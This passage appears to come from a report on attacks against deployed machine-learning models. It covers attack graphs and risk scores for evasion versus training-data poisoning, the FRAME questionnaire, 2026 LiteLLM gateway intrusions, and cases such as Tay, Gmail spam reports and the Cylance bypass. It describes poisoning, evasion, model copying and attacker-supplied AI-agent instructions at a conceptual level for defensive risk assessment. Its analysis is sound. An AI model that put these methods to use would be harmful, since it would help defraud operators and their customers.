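|---|---|---|
| World news | 59.0% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 57.3% |
| All categories | 54.1% | 53.2% |

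The overall figures combine a large loss for world news with large gains for travel and college. A fraud scorer's results could vary similarly between types of fraud. If 24 monthly models vote, the ones that have learned to recognise a new type of fraud could be outvoted for a year.

The operator chooses how quickly the model learns, but shops and customers bear much of the resulting harm. If it learns slowly, shops lose money to new kinds of fraud, and customers whose habits have recently changed have more honest payments blocked. If it learns quickly, an attacker can do more damage before anyone notices, and this may also harm the same shops and customers.

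## Attack paths that combine software flaws with evasion and poisoning

The checks in a retraining loop mostly examine data that clients submit. An intruder who exploits a flaw in an ordinary web server may be able to reach the feature store and change records directly. The operator then has to weigh the risk of a client searching for adversarial examples through the serving API against the risk of an intruder poisoning the model from inside the network. One way to compare them is to draw an attack graph, a diagram of the steps an attacker can take to reach a goal and the conditions each step requires.

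### How an attack graph works

The attack graphs that Bitton and colleagues use consist of facts and rules. A fact might be that a web server runs a flawed program, or that a firewall allows a certain connection. A rule lists the facts an attacker needs for one step and the new fact that results. Under one basic rule, an attacker can run commands on a server if:

- a program on the server accepts network connections
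- the program has a flaw that lets outsiders run commands
- the attacker can reach the program over the network

All three conditions must hold, so patching the program or blocking the connection removes the step. If they hold, the attacker's control of the server becomes a new fact that other rules can use. For example, the attacker can now reach a database that accepts connections only from that server. When several rules lead to the same fact, any one of them is enough to establish it.

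MulVAL, an open-source program, builds these graphs automatically from network scans and public databases of known flaws. Its original rules treat training data as an ordinary file, so they can show that an intruder can change the file, but not that a model on another machine will then make different predictions. Bitton and colleagues therefore wrote additional rules for machine-learning systems.

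### From network access to evasion or poisoning

One of the new rules derives query access from network access. It has four conditions: the person is malicious, a prediction service offers a serving API on a server port, the person can reach that port, and the server's access rules permit the connection. The attacker then receives the service's output, whether scores or hard labels.

Under the published rule, anyone who can connect to the service counts as having query access. The rule has no conditions for credentials, prices or query limits, so even someone the service would cut off after ten queries counts.

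Two more rules describe the attacks themselves. The table compares poisoning designed on a substitute model with evasion by hard-label search, which finds the decision boundary by trial and error.

| Condition | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious person | Yes | Yes |
| A model to attack | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge of the model's task | Yes | Yes |
| Query access | Full | Limited |
| A model open to evasion | Yes | No |
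| A model open to poisoning | No | Yes |
| A model open to transfer | No | Yes |
| Data similar to the training data | No | Yes |
| Ability to change some training inputs | No | Yes |
| Ability to change some training labels | No | Yes |
| Continuous retraining | No | Yes |

The table lists five conditions for evasion and ten for poisoning. A fraudster who can reach a fraud scorer's API probably meets all five for evasion. The poisoning condition on labels is stricter than some attacks need, since correctly labelled records can also poison a model. Query access is listed for both attacks because a poisoner still has to send the payment that the altered model will accept.

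### The example network

Bitton and colleagues apply these rules to a small company network with two firewalls. The outer firewall separates the internet from a zone that contains the company's web server and prediction service. The inner firewall separates this zone from the internal network, which contains the feature store, the training server and the model repository. Outsiders can connect to the web server and the prediction service, both of which can connect to the feature store.

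The web server runs a version of Apache with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands. The feature store is vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary-looking input. The training server builds a new model from the feature store every hour and deploys it without first testing it on live traffic. The attacker poses as a legitimate client.

Path 1 involves no break-in:

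1. The attacker connects to the prediction service from the internet.
2. The serving API gives the attacker query access with hard labels.
3. The attacker searches for an input that the model gets wrong.

Path 2 ends in poisoning:

1. The attacker connects to the web server from the internet.
2. The flaw in Apache gives the attacker control of the web server.
3. From there, the attacker connects to the feature store through the inner firewall.
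4. SQL injection lets the attacker change the stored training data.
5. The next hourly retraining produces a poisoned model.

If the model were the two-feature fraud scorer, the attacker on path 2 could relabel enough fraudulent payments as honest to change the scorer's formula, and the scorer might then let through an order it had blocked an hour earlier.

The graph is only as reliable as the facts entered into it. In the paper, the feature store listens on port 3036, but the inner firewall opens port 3306. This is surely a typing error, but if an analyst entered both numbers into MulVAL, path 2 would disappear from the graph while remaining open in the real network.

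### What eight experts considered severe

Before looking at any particular network, Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts in machine-learning attacks and computer security to rate what makes an attack severe. The experts compared pairs of attributes, such as which of two kinds of access is harder to obtain. Experts whose answers were too inconsistent had to revise them. Agreement between the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where values above 0.6 count as strong.

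| Attack | Severity |
|---|---|
| Copying a model through queries | 8.0 |
| Black-box evasion using hard labels | 7.9 |
| Black-box evasion using scores | 7.6 |
| Black-box evasion by transfer | 7.1 or 7.6, depending on the data used |
| White-box evasion | 6.9 |
| Black-box poisoning | 6.3 if targeted, 6.8 if indiscriminate |
| White-box poisoning | 5.6 |

These scores are higher for attacks that require little of the attacker. Hard-label evasion ranks above score-based evasion because more attackers can carry it out, although a service that returns confidence scores is easier to attack. Poisoning ranks low despite the damage it can do, because the attacker needs write access to the training data, which the experts considered difficult to get.

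That judgement fits a company whose training data is behind two firewalls, but not a recommender that learns from every listener's skips, because any client can write to its training data. The experts' agreement was 0.75, but they may have shared an assumption about how companies collect data.

### The published risk sums

The risk of an attack path is its impact multiplied by its likelihood. For software flaws, Bitton and colleagues take the likelihood from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way of rating flaws. The likelihood is 0.71 for a flaw that is easy to exploit, 0.61 for one of medium difficulty and 0.35 for a difficult one. They give each attack on the model one of the same three values, depending on how well the attack performs. Other conditions, such as an open port, get a likelihood of 1.

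Where an attacker has to complete several steps, the likelihoods are multiplied. The impact is 0.33 for tampering with predictions, and 0.66 for tampering combined with denial of service. Hard-label evasion counts as performing moderately well and poisoning as performing poorly, which gives:

Path 1: 0.61 × 0.33 = 0.20

Path 2: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10

Bitton and colleagues conclude that the operator should deal with path 1 first. Poisoning has twice the impact, but the attacker has to exploit two software flaws before it can begin.

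Their formula for alternative routes also gives the effect of closing each path. Path 1 succeeds with a likelihood of 0.61 and path 2 with 0.15, so the likelihood that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.39 × 0.85, or 0.67. Closing path 2 reduces this only to 0.61, while closing path 1 reduces it to 0.15. An operator could still reasonably patch Apache first, because closing path 2 may take only a software update, whereas no update makes a model immune to evasion.

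### How stable the priority is

The order of the two paths depends on a few disputable numbers, and the table shows the effect of changing them. Only the first row comes from the paper, and the others are recalculations.

| Assumption | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A poorly performing attack has a likelihood of 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Client requests feed training directly | 0.20 | 0.23 |
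| Poisoning counts only as tampering | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Client requests feed training directly, and poisoning counts only as tampering | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The second row follows from an inconsistency in the paper. The formula for attacks on models assigns 0.71 to low performance and 0.35 to high performance, but the worked example uses 0.35 for low performance. An analyst who programmed the printed formula would get 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.71 × 0.66 = 0.20 for path 2, and the priority would disappear. The formula is probably a copying error, since it would make attacks that work badly more likely to succeed.

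The third row instead changes the network by assuming that the operator trains on what clients send. An attacker can then submit poison through the serving API without breaking into the web server or the feature store. The calculation no longer includes either break-in, leaving 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.23, which puts poisoning above evasion. The 0.35 may be too high here, because a client can only add its own records, while an intruder in the feature store can edit everyone's.

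The impact of 0.66 is doubtful too. Path 2 uses targeted poisoning, which makes the model give wrong predictions for chosen inputs. Elsewhere, the paper classifies targeted poisoning only as tampering, and indiscriminate poisoning as both tampering and denial of service. With an impact of 0.33, poisoning would rank below evasion even when the service trains directly on client requests.

Whether poisoning or evasion carries the greater risk therefore depends largely on how much more harm poisoning does. On path 2, poisoning would have to do about 4.0 times as much harm as evasion to carry the greater risk (0.61 divided by 0.15). Without the break-ins, it would have to do 1.7 times as much (0.61 divided by 0.35).

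An operator can estimate this ratio from its own losses. An adversarial example may work only once, while a poisoned fraud scorer keeps accepting similar payments. For a service that trains directly on client data, a ratio above 1.7 seems quite plausible.

### Independence and fixed probabilities

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. But an attacker skilled enough to design effective poisoned data can probably also exploit a known flaw in Apache. If every attacker who could poison the model could also manage both break-ins, the likelihood of path 2 would be 0.35 instead of 0.15, and its risk would be 0.23, higher than that of path 1.

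Dependence can also reduce the operator's risk. If the first break-in usually sets off an alarm, few attackers will reach the feature store, however easy it is to exploit. With individual likelihoods of 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35, the risk for path 2 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.23.

The likelihoods 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35 are weights from the CVSS severity formula, not measurements of how often attackers succeed. They also stay the same over time, although a flaw becomes more dangerous once working attack tools circulate and harmless once the operator installs the patch.

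For evasion, success rates from published experiments can replace the fixed value of 0.61, but they vary widely. Bitton and colleagues name HopSkipJump as an example of hard-label evasion. In tests by Liu and colleagues, HopSkipJump fooled ResNet-50 on 20.5% of photographs within 1,000 queries, while DPAttack fooled it on 97.5%. Using these rates gives path 1 a risk of 0.07 or 0.32, respectively. At 0.07, path 1 would rank below path 2, so the choice of attack method alone can reverse the order of the two paths.

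The graph's structure is more reliable than the probabilities calculated from it. Path 2 requires a route from the internet to the training data regardless of those probabilities, and an operator can check whether one exists.

### Routes missing from the example

Bitton and colleagues included only two kinds of attack to keep the graph readable. Their network has at least one other route to a wrong prediction, because the feature store also supplies the inputs for live predictions. An intruder who reaches the store could delete the record of yesterday's spending on a stolen card, and the unchanged model would then score the next payment as less suspicious.

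This route requires the same two break-ins but no poisoning or retraining. If changing the stored values always produced the wrong prediction, its risk would be 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.33 = 0.14, which is higher than the published figure for path 2. An operator who protects only the copy of the data used for training would leave this route open.

The example's prediction service also has no software flaw of its own. The inner firewall gives it the same access to the feature store as the web server, so a flaw in the serving software would let an attacker start path 2 from the prediction service, even if Apache were patched.

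### A risk score from a questionnaire

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a different way to rank attacks on a model. The operators answer questions about their system with one attacker in mind, such as a seller on a shopping site. The questions cover how easily this attacker could change the training data or labels, how often the operators retrain the model, what the service returns, and how much harm each kind of failure would do.

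The score for each attack combines three things:

- feasibility, which depends on how well the attacker meets the conditions for the attack
- the success rate in published experiments on similar systems
- the impact on this particular system

The published success rates replace the fixed likelihoods of 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71. If no experiments cover a closely matching system, FRAME uses experiments on less similar systems and gives them less weight. It also rules out impossible attacks, such as a score-based attack on a service that returns only hard labels.

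Shapira and colleagues applied the method to six real systems. The table shows the scores, out of 10, for hard-label evasion and for the highest-ranked poisoning attack.

| System | Hard-label evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of product reviews | 5.98 (1st) | Not in the top five |
| Malware detection in email | 7.48 (1st) | Not in the top five |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | 5.54 (3rd) | 7.00 (1st) |
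| Ranking of product images | 7.48 (1st) | 4.69 (3rd) |
| Control of satellite beams | 7.39 (1st) | 6.41 (2nd) |
| Relevance of products to a search | 5.98 (1st) | 3.66 (3rd) |

Hard-label evasion ranks first in five of the six systems, in line with the eight experts' high severity rating. The exception is the mobile network, where the attacker controls a group of phones or other devices. Their traffic becomes part of the retraining data, so the attacker can poison that data without a break-in. This supports the recalculation for services that train directly on client requests. Direct access to training data makes poisoning a more serious threat, but not always the main one. Images and product descriptions from sellers can also enter retraining, and evasion still ranks first in those two systems.

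Both papers come from Ben-Gurion University and share an author, Asaf Shabtai, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Three specialists rated FRAME's accuracy 9 out of 10 on average, but they had seen its rankings before judging them. The evaluation included no attacks on the six systems.

The published success rates also have weaknesses. A language model extracted them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. Over half of the papers concern images, so the score for a fraud-detection model may rest largely on image experiments. The questionnaire also has no question about how many queries an attacker can make, which the specialists suggested adding. Without it, an attack that takes 20 queries can look as feasible as one that takes 20,000.

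FRAME's scores are better suited to ranking attacks on one system than to comparing systems. FRAME rescales feasibility so that the most feasible attack on a system always gets the maximum value, even if every attack on that system is difficult.

Its adjustment for defences can also make a system look safer than it is. After adversarial training, the review system's evasion score falls from 5.98 to 1.80, because Shapira and colleagues multiply it by the attack's new success rate of 30%. But the original score already includes the old success rate. If that rate was 60%, training would have halved the attack's success, and the new score should be about 3.0.

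FRAME does not trace routes through a network, so the operator has to say how easily an attacker could change the training data. An operator who doesn't know about the flaws in the web server and feature store might answer "very hard". With an attack graph, the operator can give a better answer, and FRAME can then produce a better estimate of the attack's chance of success than a fixed 0.35.

### The 2026 attacks on LiteLLM gateways

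Attackers break into AI systems through ordinary software flaws. Gund and Maniath investigated an intrusion in 2026 into a LiteLLM gateway, which passes requests to AI models. They also investigated intrusions into RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with a language model, and Kestra, which automates workflows.

They judge that the intruders probably entered the gateway by combining two flaws. A flaw in LiteLLM lets a logged-in user run commands on the server, and a flaw in a web framework that LiteLLM uses can let an outsider get past the login. According to the security vendor Penligent, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the LiteLLM flaw in June 2026 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and LiteLLM version 1.83.7 fixes it.

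An attack graph would show both flaws as conditions of one step. Fixing the framework blocks outsiders without credentials, but anyone with a valid key could still run commands until the operator also updates LiteLLM. This second route matters because roughly one in ten exposed gateways accepted an example administrator key.

The intruders first copied passwords and keys from the running gateway, including the login details for its database. They then installed cryptocurrency mining software and removed other people's mining software from the machine. Next, they used the stolen login to copy model settings and access keys from the database. They also left themselves ways to return.

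This intrusion resembles the first four steps of path 2. The intruders used a flaw in an exposed program to take control of a server, and through it they gained access to a database behind it. They did not need SQL injection, because the gateway already held a working login. If a prediction service held a login that could change the feature store, an attacker who took over the service could also skip SQL injection. The risk of path 2 would then rise from 0.10 to 0.71 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.16.

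Gund and Maniath do not report that the intruders took the final step of altering training data or predictions in any of the three intrusions. The intruders changed RAGFlow's program code, but only to copy the keys that users entered for their model providers. In Kestra, they mined cryptocurrency and collected data.

Other accounts also mainly describe theft and the misuse of computers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports sustained attacks on decoy servers running LiteLLM and similar programs, in which attackers adapted their tools to each program. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists credential theft, cryptocurrency mining, command execution and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a language model reads). However, decoys are unlikely to reveal poisoning unless they include a model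 that retrains on stored data.

A firewall can stop outsiders from connecting to a gateway, but an operator can still bring attackers' code inside the network by installing a compromised release. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* describes two releases of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to which attackers had added code that stole cloud credentials and other secrets.

An attacker who controls a gateway could also change what clients receive. Penligent reports that the company Obsidian Security demonstrated how a compromised LiteLLM gateway could rewrite a model's responses. An attacker who did this to a fraud scorer could replace "blocked" with "accepted" without finding an adversarial example or poisoning anything. The demonstration used different flaws from those in the intrusion that Gund and Maniath investigated, and it is not evidence that an intruder has rewritten responses in a real attack.

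These cases support the early steps of path 2 much better than its last one. They also suggest that the attacker's goal matters, which the risk sums leave out. Stolen keys and computing power are useful to almost any criminal, whereas a poisoned fraud scorer is useful mainly to someone planning to defraud that company. But investigators could also miss poisoning more easily, because changing a few hundred labels doesn't use much computing power or contact outside servers, as mining software does.

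### Where an operator can break the path

Several of Gund and Maniath's recommendations for gateways would remove a step or a condition from path 2. They advise operators to patch exposed software, keep management pages off the internet, store provider keys in a dedicated secret store instead of the gateway's settings, and give the gateway's database account only the permissions it needs.

For a prediction service, that last measure could mean an account that can read features but not change them. An intruder who took over the service could still read the features, but would need another flaw to poison the training data. If the service must also write a log, the operator can make that log append-only, as described earlier, and give the service a separate account for writing to it.

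Gund and Maniath also recommend blocking all outgoing connections except those the system needs. In the example network, the outer firewall lets every internal machine connect to the internet on port 80, which would help an intruder download tools and send out stolen data. Closing that port would not stop path 2, because an attacker who has changed the training data can wait for the next hourly model and query it through the serving API like any other client.

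## What has happened to services in use

Public records describe few attacks on models in live services, and some of the best-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. Many of these cases appear in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE labels some cases in the catalogue as incidents and others as exercises.

| Case | Who acted | What they used | Documented result |
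|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users | Public conversations with a chatbot | Offensive posts |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Spammers | The "not spam" button | Floods of false reports |
| VirusTotal | Unknown | A public file-sharing platform | Altered files labelled as ransomware |
| Proofpoint, 2019 | Researchers | Scores in email headers | A copy of a scoring model |
| Cylance, 2019 | Researchers | An installed copy of the product | Malware scored as harmless |

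As far as these accounts show, nobody searched for adversarial examples through a remote serving API.

### Tay and the word "poisoning"

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Anyone with an account could write to it and read its replies. Within a day it was posting racist remarks, and the company shut it down and apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). According to PCWorld, Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but did not say how the attack worked.

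Many people believed that users told Microsoft's chatbot Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated their phrases and learned them. Only the learning would be poisoning, because repeating what users typed would leave the model unchanged and the users would just be abusing a feature. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed abuse of Tay's "commenting skills", which fits repetition better. But eWeek also reports that Tay went on to produce offensive remarks of its own.

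Even that doesn't settle the question, because a chatbot can pick up the tone of a conversation without any change to its parameters. Better evidence would be Tay giving offensive replies to users who had sent it nothing offensive, in response to messages it had earlier answered harmlessly.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) say in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that Twitter users poisoned Tay, and that Microsoft let it update from live Twitter data without human approval. But they exclude Tay from their review of real attacks because people did everything by hand. That may make the attack simple, but it doesn't show whether the model changed. Tay's posts were public, so there is no doubt about what it wrote, but the evidence that its model had learned to write those posts is much weaker.

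### False reports to Gmail

Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter using ordinary accounts. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning*, from experience of Google's defences, that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". They did not need to see the filter's scores or know anything about the model. At least four large attempts took place between late November 2017 and early 2018.

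This is good evidence that criminals attempt poisoning, because it comes from the operator and the purpose of the reports is fairly clear. Bursztein doesn't say whether the filter became less accurate or how many of the false reports reached the training data, so this is no evidence that the attempts succeed.

Raff and colleagues looked specifically for examples of black-box poisoning, found none, and put its probability at about zero. The Gmail attempts suggest that people try it more often than that against services that learn from public feedback.

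Bursztein also describes simpler attacks on Gmail and app stores. One spammer hid the names of reputable websites in a part of the message that Gmail did not display. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the ranking of CNN's app. The ratings resemble poisoning, but they would have lowered the app's average score even if no model had trained on them.

### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

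VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a file and have many antivirus products scan it. Security companies also use the uploaded files in their research. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many samples uploaded within a short time. The files' code was 74% to 98% similar. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, all the samples had the same compile time, and someone had made them from one original with a tool that rewrites program code. Some could no longer run but were still classified as the same ransomware.

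AVID classifies the VirusTotal case as poisoning of incoming data. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, which copies the ATLAS record, labels it an incident and lists the attacker as unknown.

The findings show that someone flooded a shared source of data with files that received a doubtful label, but not that any company trained a model on those files or that a model then made more mistakes. "Poisoning" is a plausible reading of this case, but it depends on a guess about the uploader's intentions. Someone preparing for evasion might have uploaded much the same files to learn which altered versions antivirus products still recognised.

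### Fake faces at a tax office

The largest loss in Raff and colleagues' review came from a fraud against a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. The attackers stole photographs of other people, animated them to respond like a live person, and obtained $77 million.

This counts as evasion only in a broad sense, because the attackers imitated what the system was built to accept rather than searching for a small perturbation. They did not need to know anything about its decision boundary. Raff and colleagues argue that a cryptographic key issued in person would have prevented much of the fraud, so the best defence was outside the model.

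### The copied Proofpoint model

Unlike the mail filter discussed earlier, Proofpoint's email product exposed its scores by writing them into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US database of software flaws, warns that anyone who collects these scores can build a copy of the model and use it to write emails that score better. Researchers had demonstrated this in 2019 using filtered messages and their headers, without needing a serving API.

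A better score does not guarantee that an email will be delivered. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the copied model is one spam engine, which customers commonly combine with a broader scoring service. Raff and colleagues conclude that no particular fix was necessary because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of the system. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry for the flaw by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

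There is good evidence that the headers revealed enough to copy the engine, but it is much less clear how many malicious emails the copy could have helped reach an inbox.

The NIST entry also shows why such cases are hard to count. It lists the flaw as an "incorrect comparison", a category for ordinary programming errors, so someone searching the database for attacks on models could easily miss it.

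### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes a way to get malware past Cylance, an antivirus product that used a neural network. They worked on an installed copy, so they could query the model without limit and without the vendor seeing. They read the product's detailed logs, took its code apart and ran its scoring component on their own files. They found that the model strongly favoured text from a particular harmless program, and that adding such text to a malicious file made the model rate it as safer.

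Published success rates vary. Skylight Cyber reports success with all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives a rate of about 85%, and 50% in the vendor's own tests. CERT/CC notes that the attack would take little effort at either rate.

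BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated one component in certain circumstances. The company added checks against tampering, changed the model so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It told CERT/CC that it had fully fixed the flaw. But in September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, but had been unable to test the business edition. CERT/CC did not expect an easy solution, because the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering.

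This is the best-documented evasion of the five cases because the vendor confirmed the weakness and measured it independently. It was still a demonstration, and PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* labels it an "exercise", copying ATLAS. Criminals could have used the method after publication, particularly since the researchers had not warned the vendor first. One of the researchers told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the bypass and the article together took about a week (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

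### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The Cylance researchers had the entire model and could have calculated which changes would raise a file's score most, but they added text from another program instead. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that real attackers behave in much the same way. They pick the working method that takes the least effort, and guessing or using knowledge of the field usually takes less effort than running an algorithm from a research paper.

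Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company on some 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most of these pages differed from everything in the detector's training data. They published screenshots of 100 evasive pages and reported that the tricks they found had been known for decades.

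Their second argument concerns the system around the model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks that need many queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is mostly used. The final decision combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected it.

In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team was the last, so an attacker in a hurry might reasonably prefer the method that needs more queries. Yet of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave any cost in dollars, and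 none counted people's time.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also says there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. It takes this claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it adds little new evidence.

### Evasion that nobody notices

The phishing data contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it omits any page that the detector confidently accepted. A page made by a hard-label search that stopped just across the decision boundary would probably be in the sample, but one from an attacker who went further would not. Nobody can tell from a page how its author chose the trick either, because a changed logo looks the same whether someone guessed it or a program tried 500 alternatives. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot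 yet prove their claim.

Operators often lack the means to notice an attack. If a fraud-detection model accepts a fraudulent payment, the later chargeback reveals the mistake, but not whether the fraudster probed the model to find it. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), based on interviews at 28 organisations, found that most security engineers could neither detect attacks on machine-learning systems nor respond to them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that such attacks are far more frequent than many practitioners realise. Companies also have little reason to disclose a successful evasion, since doing so could embarrass them and help the next attacker.

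Attackers can search systematically without gradients. RayS and ADBA, two of the hard-label methods described earlier, compare directions without estimating a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one. Criminals have had tools for this kind of trial and error for years. Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against all the common antivirus products, and others that disguise files automatically and guarantee the result.

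Apruzzese and colleagues are therefore probably right about gradients, but their evidence gives an operator much less reason to dismiss attacks that rely on repeated queries. When attackers can test against an installed copy, as they could with Cylance, the operator won't see those queries.

### What practitioners report

Surveys and interviews can reveal incidents that never became public. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an interview study, found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) estimated how many incidents the media had not covered and concluded that they were less common than ordinary security incidents. Both findings are consistent with attacks that exist but are mostly simple.

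For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners how much access outsiders had to their systems. The table shows how many queries outsiders could make.

| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
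| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of these systems, and one that needs 20 against at least 29% and perhaps as many as 44%, depending on how many of the limits below 100 are also below 20. Attacks that need fewer queries therefore threaten more services, but many remain out of reach of any search by query.

Poisoning looked harder, since only 6.6% of participants said outsiders could access their training data and 71.6% said outsiders could not. These answers may understate the risk, because someone whose model retrains on customers' ratings might still describe the training data as inaccessible. Some of the datasets reported as inaccessible also contained material from public sources, which an attacker could alter before the company collected it.

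Grosse and colleagues suggest that limited access partly explains why so few incidents are known. Their survey could not test the other explanation, that attacks go unnoticed, because participants' ratings of the detectability of attacks, on a scale from 1 to 100, clustered around 50. The participants also described their own systems, and most worked for companies in Europe or North America.

The uncertainty matters when an operator decides whether to pay for a more robust model. Raff and colleagues compare the two costs with a simple formula. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and p the share of queries that are attacks. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less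 than

A · p

With 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of queries, the operator can give up 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If an error on an attack does ten times as much harm as any other error, the limit rises to 8.7 points. But if only one query in 10,000 is an attack, the limit is about 0.1 points even when errors on attacks are ten times as harmful. An operator who cannot tell these attack rates apart has little basis for deciding how much accuracy to give up. Checking a random sample of predictions by hand, as Raff and colleagues recommend, would at least put an upper bound on the rate.

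### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the security company Trend Micro submitted a case to ATLAS that it describes as a "real-world data poisoning attack" on a model hosted in the cloud. The model ran in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Trend Micro also found 1,453 AI models in registries, where operators download such packages, with weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Changing a finished model in a registry is tampering rather than poisoning, and it requires no queries to the serving API.

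In 2026, intruders on exposed model servers have mainly sought computing power and credentials. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files.

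One group sent the decoy full instructions for an AI agent meant to use the stolen model to find new targets, break into them, copy databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. The owner of the model would have paid for the computing. A day later, another address sent a script, apparently written for camera servers, to install mining software. The decoy ran neither, so Symantec learned what the attackers intended but not how often they succeeded elsewhere.

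These intruders steal a language model's computing time and want accurate answers from it, so they have no reason to poison it. Their behaviour, like that of the intruders in the LiteLLM case, is therefore little evidence of what a fraudster would do to a fraud scorer. Symantec's decoy also gave attackers no reason to attempt evasion, since it did not approve payments or block malware.

The decoy does show how quickly strangers find an open interface and how readily they use other people's keys. Stolen keys weaken two of the defences described earlier. An attacker who uses one to search for adversarial examples pays nothing per query, so pricing no longer limits the search. If the operator detects the search and closes the account, it locks out the customer whose key was stolen.
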